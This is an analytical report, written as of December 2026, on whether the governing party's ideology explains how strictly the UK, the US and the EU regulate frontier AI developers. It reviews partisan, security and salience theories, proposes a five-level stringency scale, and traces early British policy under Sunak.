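# How governing-party ideology shapes frontier AI regulation in the UK, the US and the EU

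## Frontier AI rules, party ideology and who governs

Since 2023, governments in the UK, the US and the EU have been deciding what to demand of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The British record casts doubt on the assumption, based on long-running arguments between left and right over business regulation, that left-wing governments will regulate these companies more than right-wing ones. A Conservative government under Rishi Sunak held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests new models. The Labour Party promised binding rules in 2024 and won a large majority, but had not passed them by December 2026.

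On 6 December 2026 Labour's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could lead to Britain losing access to the most advanced models, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, presented his remarks alongside those of Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Conservatives had not legislated either, and the Bletchley summit produced only voluntary commitments. This leaves the puzzle of why the law on frontier developers did not change when the governing party did.

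Several explanations compete. According to the partisan hypothesis, the party composition of government is a major cause of differences in policy. According to the security hypothesis, a perceived threat to national security moves governments of left and right to similar rules. According to the salience hypothesis, when people give an issue a lot of attention and think it very important, policy moves towards what most voters want, whichever party governs. Reynolds's reason fits none of these neatly. He was worried about a country depending on models that foreign companies build and could withhold.

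### What counts as a frontier AI rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that develop them. A single model that can write software, answer medical questions and plan a cyberattack does not fit under any one sector's regulator. Which models are the most capable also changes over time, and lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have often based it on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act classes the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

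A rule on frontier developers applies to building, testing or releasing a frontier model, whatever customers later do with it. Newspapers also use "AI regulation" for several other kinds of policy. Governments promote AI with research money or help for data centres. They buy AI, and can attach conditions to the contract. They control exports by deciding which foreigners may obtain chips or models. They also regulate particular uses, such as software that sifts job applications, where the duties fall largely on the employer or on the firm that sells the software.

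A government can loosen one set of AI rules while it tightens another, as the EU did in 2026. On 29 May the Council and the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, which delayed the rules for a list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, until December 2027. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that high-risk systems were supposed to follow. But enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026).

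The American example is starker. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, including its reporting duties for frontier developers. In June 2026 his administration cited national security in placing export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For about two and a half weeks, the government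 had used foreign trade policy to impose restrictions that no American law on AI developers gave it the power to impose.

Such combinations are easier to understand by looking at who decides and who pays. A president can impose export controls without a vote in Congress, but a statute on developers must pass both chambers. Rules on hiring software impose small costs on many employers, whose trade associations will complain, while rules on frontier models impose costs on a few very large companies. A government may also want the technology while fearing it. In October 2026 the British government announced that it would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, after pilots had found and fixed more than a thousand potential weaknesses. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), also raised the possibility of new arrangements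 for reporting serious AI incidents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

### A scale of stringency

In this report, "stringency" means how much the state can demand of a frontier developer. The scale below was created for this report to compare governments by stringency.

| Level | What the state can demand | A real instrument at that level |
|---|---|---|
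| 0 | Nothing | The UK white paper of March 2023, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply and put no duty on model developers |
| 1 | Voluntary commitments | AISI's tests of models that companies choose to share |
| 2 | Compulsory disclosure | President Biden's executive order of October 2023, under which developers had to report large training runs and safety-test results to the federal government |
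| 3 | Compulsory testing or access | The EU AI Act's duty on developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave |
| 4 | Power to block or withdraw a model | The European Commission's power, under the same Act, to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

A government's score is the highest level that its rules on developers reach while in force. Speeches, strategies and bills do not count. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School, draws a similar distinction when it asks, among other things, why some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments and others do not. The export controls of June 2026 had a level 4 effect, but they do not raise the American score because they were not a rule on developers. The report still has to discuss them, because omitting them would make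 the Trump administration look more hands-off than it was.

By this measure, Britain was at level 1 at the end of Sunak's government, throughout Keir Starmer's, and under Andy Burnham up to December 2026. A House of Commons committee confirmed in November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, that AISI is not a regulator, and that its work relies on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework, some of which correspond closely to the levels Britain has not reached: mandatory incident reporting (level 2), statutory access to models (level 3) and a power to halt deployment (level 4). Byrne chairs the committee, and its other members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties.

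On 19 October 2026 the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, aimed at learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If she is right, the clause would take Britain's score to level 3 once it became law and ministers brought the powers into force.

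The scale's main weakness is that it measures what the law says rather than how well it is enforced. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, which put the EU at level 3, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when it gained the power to fine developers or have models withdrawn and the EU reached level 4. The scale can also understate what a state can do without legal powers. AISI could not legally demand anything, yet it had early access to American models and found that two of OpenAI's could break its hardest hacking test. British officials fear that the institute might lose that access if a regulator were created, Constantin noted, citing *The Guardian*. If they are right, a move up the scale could leave the state knowing less about the models it was trying to govern. The levels are also only a ranking, so the step from 1 to 2 may not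 be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

### Left, right and the second dimension

The economic left favours more taxation, public spending and regulation, while the economic right leaves more to markets. Parties also disagree about culture, authority and nation, including immigration, policing, traditional morality and how much sovereignty to share with other countries. Political scientists call this the second dimension, because a party's economic position does not determine where it stands on these issues. Frontier AI involves both dimensions. Whether to make a company test its product looks like an ordinary economic question, but whether a foreign company should control a technology that matters to national defence looks more like a question of sovereignty.

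One of the two main ways researchers place parties on these dimensions is to ask experts. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which has run every few years since 1999, political scientists who specialise in a European country rate its parties from 0 to 10, with separate scales for economic left and right and for the second dimension. The organisers then average the ratings. Experts can take account of what a party does as well as what it promises. But if an expert rates a party as left-wing because it regulated, using that rating to explain the regulation is circular.

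The other way is to code what parties write. In the Manifesto Project, trained coders split each election manifesto into single statements and assign every statement to one of several dozen categories. The project's standard left–right score is

score = R − L

where R is the percentage of statements in thirteen categories that the project counts as right-wing and L the percentage in thirteen that it counts as left-wing. A manifesto with 30 per cent of its statements in the right-wing categories and 18 per cent in the left-wing ones scores +12. Two features of this score matter for AI. It adds economic items, such as free enterprise, to items from the second dimension, such as law and order, so it cannot tell a free-market party from a nationalist one. And market regulation is itself one of the left-wing categories. Labour's 2024 promise to bind AI developers would most naturally go there,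 which means that a small part of any link between "left" and "promises to regulate AI" comes from the arithmetic. For the United States, researchers more often infer positions from how members of Congress vote.

All these methods are least informative about a divided party. If half a party's politicians stand at 3 on some question and half at 7, their average is 5, the same as for a party united in the middle. On AI, "the right" includes free-market conservatives, who see rules as a burden on firms and an advantage to China, and populists, who distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs and children. Among Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas led an attempt in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI, while Josh Hawley of Missouri has pressed for binding safety tests. The left is also split, between growth-minded politicians, who want the investment and better public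 services that AI might bring, and precautionary ones, who want evidence of safety before release. Both kinds can sit in the same parliamentary party, as Reynolds and Byrne do. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the Labour government was still struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

A party can also change direction between surveys. In his first speech to Parliament as prime minister, Burnham promised to end the legacy of Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative who privatised much of British industry in the 1980s (The Irish Times, *Burnham sets out his stall as Starmer leaves a parting headache*, 2026). On economics, that sounds like a move to the left of Starmer, which a dataset that records only "Labour" would miss. A similar shift is harder to find in his government's frontier AI policy, given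 what his business secretary said in December.

### Who governs, and how each system makes law

In the UK the prime minister leads whichever party commands the House of Commons, and since 2015 that party has almost always formed the cabinet alone. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them. A British government with a solid majority therefore faces very few veto players, the political science term for people or bodies whose agreement a policy change requires. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024, so the opposition could not have blocked a frontier AI law. The reasons there is no such law must lie within the government or outside the country.

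More actors can block legislation in the US. A bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The filibuster lets a minority of senators hold up most bills, so even a party that controls the House, the Senate and the presidency usually needs some votes from the other side. Presidents therefore often act through executive orders and agencies, such as the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. States also make their own laws, unless Congress chooses preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing such laws.

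The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as St. George (2026) reported in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Even then, the Democrats will not have enough votes to override a Trump veto. They won at least 260 House seats, and an override takes 290 votes if every member votes. In the Senate, they and two allied independents will have 56 of the 67 votes required.

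The EU has no governing party. The Commission, which proposes laws, has one member from each of the 27 countries, nominated by national governments from different parties. Its president since 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, comes from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The Council consists of ministers from the national governments, and normally needs 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, to pass a law. Its party balance shifts with national elections. The European Parliament must also agree, and no political group has a majority there. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Council and the Parliament made changes, including adding the chapter on general-purpose models, before the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the European Parliament briefing. Calling the Act a law of the left or of the right would mean treating one of these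 three institutions as if it were the whole EU.

| Place and period | Executive | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | Conservative majority in the Commons |
| UK, July 2024 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer, Labour | Labour majority in the Commons |
| UK, from July 2026 | Andy Burnham, Labour | The same Parliament, with a Labour majority |
| US, January 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican House, Democratic Senate |
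| US, from January 2025 | Donald Trump, Republican | Republican House and Senate |
| US, from January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Democratic House and Senate, elected in November 2026 |
| EU, 2023 to November 2024 | Von der Leyen's first Commission; president from the EPP | No majority in Parliament, EPP the largest group (a new Parliament sat from July 2024); 27 governments in the Council |
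| EU, from December 2024 | Von der Leyen's second Commission; president from the EPP | No majority in Parliament, EPP the largest group, with more seats to its right than before the 2024 election; 27 governments in the Council |

Some of these changes test the effect of governing-party ideology better than others. In Britain in 2024, the governing party changed while the institutions stayed the same, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. In Washington in January 2025, the presidency and the Senate changed hands together, so their effects are harder to separate. The EU's 2024 election moved the Parliament to the right, but the Commission president kept her job. Labour declared Andy Burnham leader on 17 July 2026, and he was due to become prime minister the following Monday, as CBS News reported in *Andy Burnham to become U.K.'s prime minister Monday* (2026). Because Labour stays in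 power, a change of governing party could not explain any tightening of British rules on frontier developers under him.

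## What research on parties and regulation predicts

Political scientists have been testing for about fifty years whether left-wing and right-wing governments adopt different policies. Most of their studies concern unemployment, public spending and market regulation, and none of those discussed below deals with AI. But they indicate how large party effects tend to be and under what conditions they disappear, which is enough to make testable predictions about frontier AI.

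### From voters' interests to policy

Hibbs (1977) argued in *Political Parties and Macroeconomic Policy* that people on lower incomes do best when unemployment is low, even if inflation is then higher, and that people on higher incomes prefer the reverse. He therefore expected governments to favour low unemployment or low inflation depending on whose votes they rely on. Across 12 countries in Western Europe and North America, he found that average unemployment was lower and inflation higher where labour or socialist parties had held office for more of the years from 1945 to 1969. He also found that unemployment in the United States and Britain tended to fall under Democratic and Labour governments and to rise under Republican and Conservative ones.

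His comparison across countries is the weaker of these results. A country with strong trade unions might elect left-wing governments and also have low unemployment, without the governments causing the low unemployment. Studying one country before and after a change of government removes most of these lasting differences, but not the effects of other events at the time. The British change of government in 2024 offers the same advantage for studying frontier AI regulation.

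Schmidt (1996), in *When parties matter*, set out the assumptions behind the partisan hypothesis. They are that groups of voters have distinct interests, that parties' programmes broadly reflect their supporters' interests, and that a governing party chooses policies that suit those supporters and its own aims, and has the power to carry them out. If these assumptions hold, a change of governing party should change policy. Schmidt thought the hypothesis did well for what governments directly produce, such as laws, taxes and spending, and badly for results such as economic growth, which depend mostly on private companies. Governments directly set the stringency of frontier AI regulation, so it is at least the kind of policy the hypothesis is suited to explain.

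However, the link from voters to parties looks weak for AI regulation. Factory workers have an obvious interest in unemployment policy, but no occupation has a comparable interest in whether a company must let the state test a model before release. A few companies bear the costs of such a rule, while any benefits are spread over everyone.

Parties might still differ without that link. Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2021), in *Bringing agency back into the study of partisan politics*, argued that politicians form their own convictions over long careers inside a party, and that these need not match what their voters currently want. They also noted that the evidence for the voter link is patchy. In earlier work by Zohlnhöfer and a colleague, the class make-up of left-wing parties' voters affected policy on subsidies in the way the theory predicts, but not policy on privatisation or product markets.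 If politicians' convictions shape policy, then policy depends a good deal on whether someone like Reynolds or someone like Byrne holds the relevant post.

Schmidt also found that parties divide differently on different subjects. On public employment, the left disagreed with all the other parties. On the welfare state, Christian democrats, the moderate conservative parties common in continental Europe, often sided with social democrats. European integration caused splits within both the left and the right in Britain and most Nordic countries. Frontier AI may resemble European integration more than public employment. If so, a government's party label would be a poor guide to its policy, even if politicians' beliefs mattered a great deal.

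### How much room the governing party has

Schmidt's main qualification is that party effects should be large in majoritarian systems, where one party usually controls both the government and the legislature, and small where many veto players share power. To measure constraints on central government, he gave each country one point for each of six features: EU membership, federalism, a constitution that is hard to amend, a strong second chamber, an independent central bank and frequent referendums. For 1960 to 1990, Britain scored 1 and the US 5, against an average of 2.04 for 23 democracies. Britain's one point must have come from EU membership, and it has since left the EU.

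Schmidt also estimated how much parties and constraints mattered for the growth of public spending between 1960 and 1994. Before 1980, spending grew about 0.5 percentage points of GDP a year faster under a cabinet made up entirely of left-wing ministers than under a cabinet with none, other things equal. After 1980, growth was about 0.4 points slower under conservative cabinets. It was also about 0.3 points slower with America's score for constraints than with Britain's, whoever governed. These effects are sizeable if they persist for a whole parliament. But Schmidt set the left's share of cabinet seats to zero from 1980 onwards and the conservatives' share to zero before then, so the model could not detect any effect of the left in the later period or of conservatives in the earlier one.

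Schmidt's data show no left-wing cabinet in the US between 1950 and 1994, because he classed the Democrats as a centre party. Findings about "left governments" in such research are therefore mostly about social democrats in Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and apply to Joe Biden's administration only by analogy.

When opposition parties share power, it can be hard to tell which party to credit for a law. In Germany in the early 1990s, the Social Democrats were in opposition nationally but dominated the second chamber, so major laws were compromises between government and opposition. It would be a mistake to attribute those laws to the governing Christian Democrats alone, and a researcher could make the same kind of mistake with the EU's AI Act.

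Smith and Urpelainen (2015), in *Windows of opportunity*, tested a similar condition on product market regulation, such as rules on who may enter an industry and what prices companies may charge. They noted that left and right had differed modestly on these rules, although earlier research had emphasised the differences. Using data on 29 countries from 1978 to 2007, they found that party mattered only when neither the government nor the legislature was fragmented. Otherwise, a coalition partner or a legislature split among many parties could block the government's plans.

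Labour has governed alone with a large majority since 2024, so it meets this condition about as well as any government could. If party ideology drives frontier AI rules anywhere, the effect should be visible in Britain. Finding no party effect in Washington or Brussels would be less informative than finding none in Britain, because parties there could hold strong preferences and still fail to enact them.

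The condition applies mainly to legislation. From Schmidt's index, we would expect parties to have little effect on American statutes, but the index is a poor guide to executive orders, which presidents issue and revoke alone.

### What the tests on regulation found

The broadest test covers 13 policy fields, from pensions and labour markets to finance and corporate governance, in 23 rich democracies between 1973 and 2013. *The politics of (de)liberalization* (Garritzmann and Seng, 2024) uses a database that records the direction and importance of reforms, and combines them into two yearly scores for each country. One measures liberalisation, the removal of restrictions on markets. The other measures de-liberalisation, the addition of restrictions, which would include a new duty on AI developers.

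A cabinet consisting entirely of left-wing ministers scored about 0.6 points a year higher on de-liberalisation than a cabinet with none. The average score was 2.16 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores typically vary, was 2.33, according to the online appendix by Garritzmann and Seng. The effect is real but, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, easy to miss in any single country. In liberal market economies, a group that includes Britain and the US, the estimate rises to about 1.7 points, or nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. That larger figure rests on fewer governments, and Garritzmann and Seng advised caution about it because some of their models for these smaller groups did not work properly.

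Their other results give the partisan hypothesis less support. Differences between cabinets accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in de-liberalisation, compared with 22 per cent for liberalisation, so which government was in office had more to do with when countries removed restrictions than with when they added them. Parties' manifesto positions on the economy had no statistically significant effect on either score for the whole period. Garritzmann and Seng took this as a sign that cultural positions, the second dimension, also affect economic reform. It could equally mean that manifestos are a poor measure of what parties do in office, in which case Labour's 2024 promise to bind AI developers would be weak evidence that it will do so.

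They also found stronger party effects after 1993 than before, contrary to the common view that globalisation has left governments with little choice. Schmitt and Zohlnhöfer (2017), in *Partisan differences and the interventionist state in advanced democracies*, studied changes in product market regulation, subsidies, business taxes and social spending in 21 OECD countries between 1980 and 2015. Differences between parties tended to grow with globalisation for all of these except product market regulation, which is the closest of the four to a rule on what an AI company may release.

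Their finding that party differences became visible only after a government had been in office for about one term matters more for Britain. By December 2026 Labour had governed for 29 months, roughly half a full parliament. The lack of a British frontier AI law by then counts against the partisan hypothesis, but less than it would in 2029. An American president can issue an executive order much sooner, so the same allowance should not apply in the US.

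The clearest case of parties not mattering comes from research on the "regulatory welfare state", meaning rules that protect vulnerable people without much government spending, such as limits on when a company may cut off a household's electricity. *Rise of the regulatory welfare state* (Haber 2017) compared electricity and water services in Israel and concluded that party politics had little to do with rules of this kind. *Quiet Politics of Employment Protection Legislation* (Voigt and Zohlnhöfer 2020) looked at laws against dismissal, where party conflict would be most expected because these laws cost employers money and trade unions care deeply about them.

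Voigt and Zohlnhöfer examined 124 cabinets in 21 democracies between 1985 and 2013, using an OECD scale from 0 to 6 to measure how strictly the law protects jobs. They found very few party effects. One exception was that Christian democrats were more willing to weaken protection for permanent workers when they governed with a left-wing party that stressed social justice. Voigt and Zohlnhöfer suspected that the two parties could share the blame, since unhappy voters had no credible defender of job protection left in opposition. Their best explanation for the general lack of party effects was that high unemployment had pushed the main parties to agree that some loosening was necessary.

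That last suggestion has a close parallel in AI. Parties with different ideologies may adopt the same policy because they accept the same account of an economic problem, such as slow growth or the risk of losing investment. In the data, this would look the same as ideology having no influence.

Reviewers have not settled how strong party effects are in general. Beckmann and colleagues (2020) judged the evidence somewhat less ambiguous for regulation than for the other effects of ideology on government activity that they reviewed, while Bergman (2024) noted that newer studies have challenged the strong effects that Hibbs and others found. *The Retreat of the Interventionist State in Advanced Democracies*, a 2017 review of 130 quantitative studies, reported that OECD governments of both left and right had cut back intervention since 1980 on every measure it covered, differing mostly in how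 fast they did so.

### Why public attention could widen the gap or close it

When few voters pay attention to an issue, companies have an advantage whichever party governs. Pepper Culpepper makes this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Takeover law is technical and seldom in the news, so ministers relied on managers' expertise and often left the drafting to committees where business was well represented. Politicians would have gained few votes by opposing the managers. Once an issue becomes prominent, expertise counts for less and politicians have a reason to act against companies' wishes.

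Frontier AI has some of these features, since the companies know more about their models than anyone else. Culpepper's argument would predict voluntary commitments under governments of either party as long as the public paid little attention to the issue.

It is less clear how rising attention affects the differences between parties. Garritzmann and Seng expected parties to differ more on prominent issues, because voters then reward a party for delivering what it promised. The median voter theorem predicts the opposite. Suppose voters disagree about how strict AI rules should be, and the voter in the middle wants level 3. If one party offers level 1 and its rival offers level 3, more than half the electorate will prefer the rival, because everyone who wants more than level 2 is closer to its position. The first party has to move towards 3 or lose. *Macroeconomics and Politics* states more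 generally that two parties that care only about winning office will follow the same policy once elected.

The theorem applies only to issues salient enough to affect how people vote. A party can hold an unpopular position on AI without losing many votes if people vote mainly on wages and hospitals. The theorem also assumes that parties want only to win. Politicians with strong convictions, like those Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer describe, may accept some risk of defeat to get the policy they believe in.

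How public attention to AI affects the parties depends on whether their voters agree. If most Labour and most Conservative voters want stricter rules, more attention should push both parties towards them. If Democratic voters come to want strict rules and Republican voters come to oppose them, more attention gives each party a reason to please its own voters, especially where candidates must first win a primary. Polls can show whether a country's voters agree about AI rules, but not how many will change their vote over the issue.

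Schmitt and Zohlnhöfer's results suggest that the effect of salience depends on the size of a country's economic problems. In prominent areas (social spending and corporate taxation), they found party differences only when economic problems were small. In less prominent areas (product market regulation and subsidies), economic problems made party differences larger. One reading is that governments under economic pressure do what they think they must when the public is watching, but can follow their beliefs when it is not. Voigt and Zohlnhöfer give a reason not to attribute every missing party effect to quiet politics. German labour market reforms that included weaker job protection stayed in the news for years, yet party effects on job protection law were still hard to find.

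### When a threat brings parties together

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a subject becomes a security issue when someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. The government can then take measures that would otherwise be hard to justify, including secrecy and emergency powers. If the audience rejects the argument, the subject stays in ordinary politics.

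This theory does not by itself predict that left and right will adopt the same rules. The security hypothesis also assumes that both parties believe in the threat, expect blame if they ignore it, and favour the same response. The last assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, because national security can be an argument for either adding or removing rules. A minister who fears that hackers will use a powerful model has a reason to require tests before its release, while one who fears that China will overtake American companies has a reason to remove rules that slow those companies down. A government could hold both views.

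A security threat can also change who decides. It may produce a strict measure in a country with many veto players even if legislators have not changed their views, as with the American export controls of June 2026.

The case that parties converge usually starts with shocks, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Six weeks later, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. But the parties did not keep agreeing, even on closely related questions. In October 2002, House Republicans voted 215 to 6 to authorise war against Iraq, while Democrats voted 126 to 81 against. In Britain in November 2005, four months after bombers killed 52 people in London, the Commons defeated a plan by Tony Blair's centre-left Labour government to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. The Conservatives, the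 main party of the right, voted against the plan.

More systematic evidence supports this. Wolfgang Wagner and colleagues, in *Party politics at the water's edge* (2018), used expert ratings of European parties and votes in parliament to compare parties' support for sending troops abroad. Support was lowest on the far left, rose towards the centre-right and dropped again on the far right. Left and right differed even though governments often appeal for unity on this subject. Guy Whitten and Laron Williams, in *Buttery Guns and Welfare Hawks* (2011), argued that a single left–right score can hide party effects on military spending, because defence contracts create jobs, which appeals to parties that would otherwise prefer welfare to weapons.

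None of these cases involves regulating a private company's product. Sending soldiers abroad leads to deaths, and detention without charge threatens civil liberties, so parties have reasons to oppose them that may not apply to a testing rule for AI models. The cases do suggest that parties are most likely to agree soon after a shock and on measures with few obvious victims. They give little support to the idea that calling something a security matter ends party conflict.

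### A worked example

The competing claims are easier to compare as an equation:

stringency = a + b·Left + c·Salience + d·(Left × Salience)

Left is 1 for a left-wing government and 0 for a right-wing one. Salience runs from 0, when almost nobody is paying attention, to 4, when the issue dominates the news. For a right-wing government the terms containing Left vanish, which leaves a + c·Salience. For a left-wing government the total is a + b + c·Salience + d·Salience. Subtracting the first from the second gives the party gap:

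gap = b + d·Salience

The gap is b when salience is zero, and each extra point of salience changes it by d. The table shows the results for d = −0.25 and d = +0.25, using invented values of a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Salience | Right-wing government | Left-wing government, d = −0.25 | Gap | Left-wing government, d = +0.25 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
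| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With the negative value, the right-wing government catches up with the left-wing one when attention grows, as the median voter theorem would suggest. With the positive value, attention moves both governments towards stricter rules but moves the left-wing one further, as one would expect if its own voters cared more.

Threat can replace salience in the model, where e is its effect on a right-wing government and f is how much that effect differs under a left-wing government. The gap between left and right is then b + f·Threat. Suppose a = 0, b = 1 and e = 0.5. If f = −0.25, a threat of 2 puts the right at 1 and the left at 1.5, and a threat of 4 puts both at 2. This is the security hypothesis in its pure form. If f = +0.25, a threat of 4 puts the right at 2 and the left at 4, so the gap is 2, double its size at zero threat. If f = −0.5, the same threat puts the right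 at 2 and the left at 1, so the right, with its stronger instinct for order and national defence, becomes the stricter regulator.

Fractional values make sense only as averages over many governments, since a law either compels disclosure or does not. The arithmetic also treats the levels as evenly spaced, although they are only a ranking. It still shows why a simple comparison of left and right can mislead. In the f = −0.25 example, a researcher who looked only at moments of high threat would find no party gap and might conclude that ideology never mattered, although b was 1 throughout.

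### Predictions and the shortage of cases

To test these ideas on real governments, we have to decide which lawmakers to credit for a rule. If a duty takes effect on a date fixed earlier, we credit it to the lawmakers who adopted it. For example, the European Commission's enforcement powers of August 2026 came from a law that the EU had agreed by 2024, so they are weak evidence about the Parliament elected afterwards.

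| Hypothesis | UK | US | EU | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | By the end of its first term, Labour sets stricter rules than the Conservatives did | Executive orders become stricter under Democrats and looser under Republicans; federal statutes change little | New laws become slightly looser after the Parliament's move to the right in 2024 | Labour completes a full term at the Conservatives' level; a Republican president keeps or tightens a Democrat's rules; the more right-wing Parliament backs stricter new laws |
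| Security | Rules tighten after a serious threat under either party, with the main opposition party's support | Presidents of both parties adopt similar controls, and security bills win votes from both parties | Left-wing and right-wing national governments support the same security rules | Both parties accept that a threat is serious, yet rules do not change or the parties pull in opposite directions |
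| Salience | Ministers of either party rely on voluntary arrangements while attention is low, and follow majority opinion when it is high | Both parties move towards majority opinion as attention rises, though vetoes may delay a law | National governments and the Parliament's main groups move towards majority opinion as attention rises | Attention stays high and most voters agree, yet governments do not move; or the parties move apart |

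Some outcomes would fit all three hypotheses, such as Labour passing a strict law after a heavily publicised cyberattack. Cases in which the predictions conflict are more useful, such as a Republican administration tightening rules after an incident, or a threat that alarms officials but that the public barely notices. Most of the relevant events had already happened by December 2026, so the predictions have value only because they follow from research on other subjects, most of which predates the events.

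Between 2023 and 2026 there were three British governments, two American administrations and two European Commissions. The Commissions have no single governing party, which leaves five observations. An equation with both salience and threat has six coefficients, a to f, so many different sets of values would fit the five observations perfectly, including some in which b is zero.

Counting months instead of governments would make the sample look larger without adding much information. Garritzmann and Seng criticized much of the earlier research for treating each year as a new test of party influence, which produces too much confidence in the result because a government usually stays the same from one year to the next. They grouped the years under each cabinet in their statistical model. That works for hundreds of cabinets, but five would still be a small sample. Legislators' votes on AI bills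 provide many more observations, but they show what individual politicians support rather than what governments do.

Two changes of governing party can establish little about whether party affects policy. If party had no effect, and policy after each change was equally likely to move in the direction the partisan hypothesis predicts or in the opposite one, both changes would still fit the hypothesis one time in four. Getting that probability below one in twenty, a common threshold for statistical significance, would take five changes, all in the predicted direction. The cases also aren't independent, because governments watch each other and the same companies lobby all of them.

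The timing of the two changes of government helps separate the effect of ideology from that of technical progress. Models became far more capable throughout the period, which could have led any government to tighten its rules. But Britain moved from right to left in July 2024, and the US moved from left to right six months later. Stronger models should have pushed both countries the same way, while the partisan hypothesis predicts that they would go in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments have different stakes in the industry. Most of the leading developers are American, so a president may regulate them lightly to help companies at home, and a British minister may do so for fear of losing access to their models.

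## 2023 to mid-2024: the first frontier rules in three systems

Between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and July 2024, Britain, the US and the EU each adopted a first policy on frontier developers. Britain's Conservative government relied on voluntary cooperation, the Democratic administration in the US ordered companies to report to it, and the EU made testing compulsory by law. The British and American choices look like good evidence for the partisan hypothesis. The EU's negotiations fit it much less well, because governments of the left, centre and right jointly opposed strict rules.

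### Britain under Sunak

In March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out ministers' case against new law. Ministers thought that an AI system's risk depends mainly on what people use it for. A chatbot that summarises an article poses little danger, but the same model could do real harm if it gives medical advice. Existing regulators already understood medicine, finance and other sectors, so ministers gave them five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, without making them legally binding. They feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to eventually require regulators to take account of the principles, but were ready to drop that duty if the voluntary approach worked.

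This reasoning was weakest for large language models. Ministers conceded that these models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, yet thought it "premature" to act on them specifically. They did suggest that the government could monitor how much computation developers used for training, which might involve "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". The Conservatives did not adopt such a requirement, but President Biden imposed one in the US seven months after they suggested it.

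Rishi Sunak's emphasis changed within eight weeks of the white paper. On 24 May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The white paper had mentioned existential risk only as an example of the unlikely dangers that a central government team would monitor. The three companies agreed to work with a new taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding.

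Sunak (2023) gave his reasons for acting in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October. The government had just published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks, and noted that hundreds of experts and many of the biggest developers had also warned of extreme risks. He thought a loss of human control over AI was unlikely, but serious enough to prepare for. He said companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He also had an economic reason to act, because he expected leadership in safe AI to bring jobs and investment to Britain.

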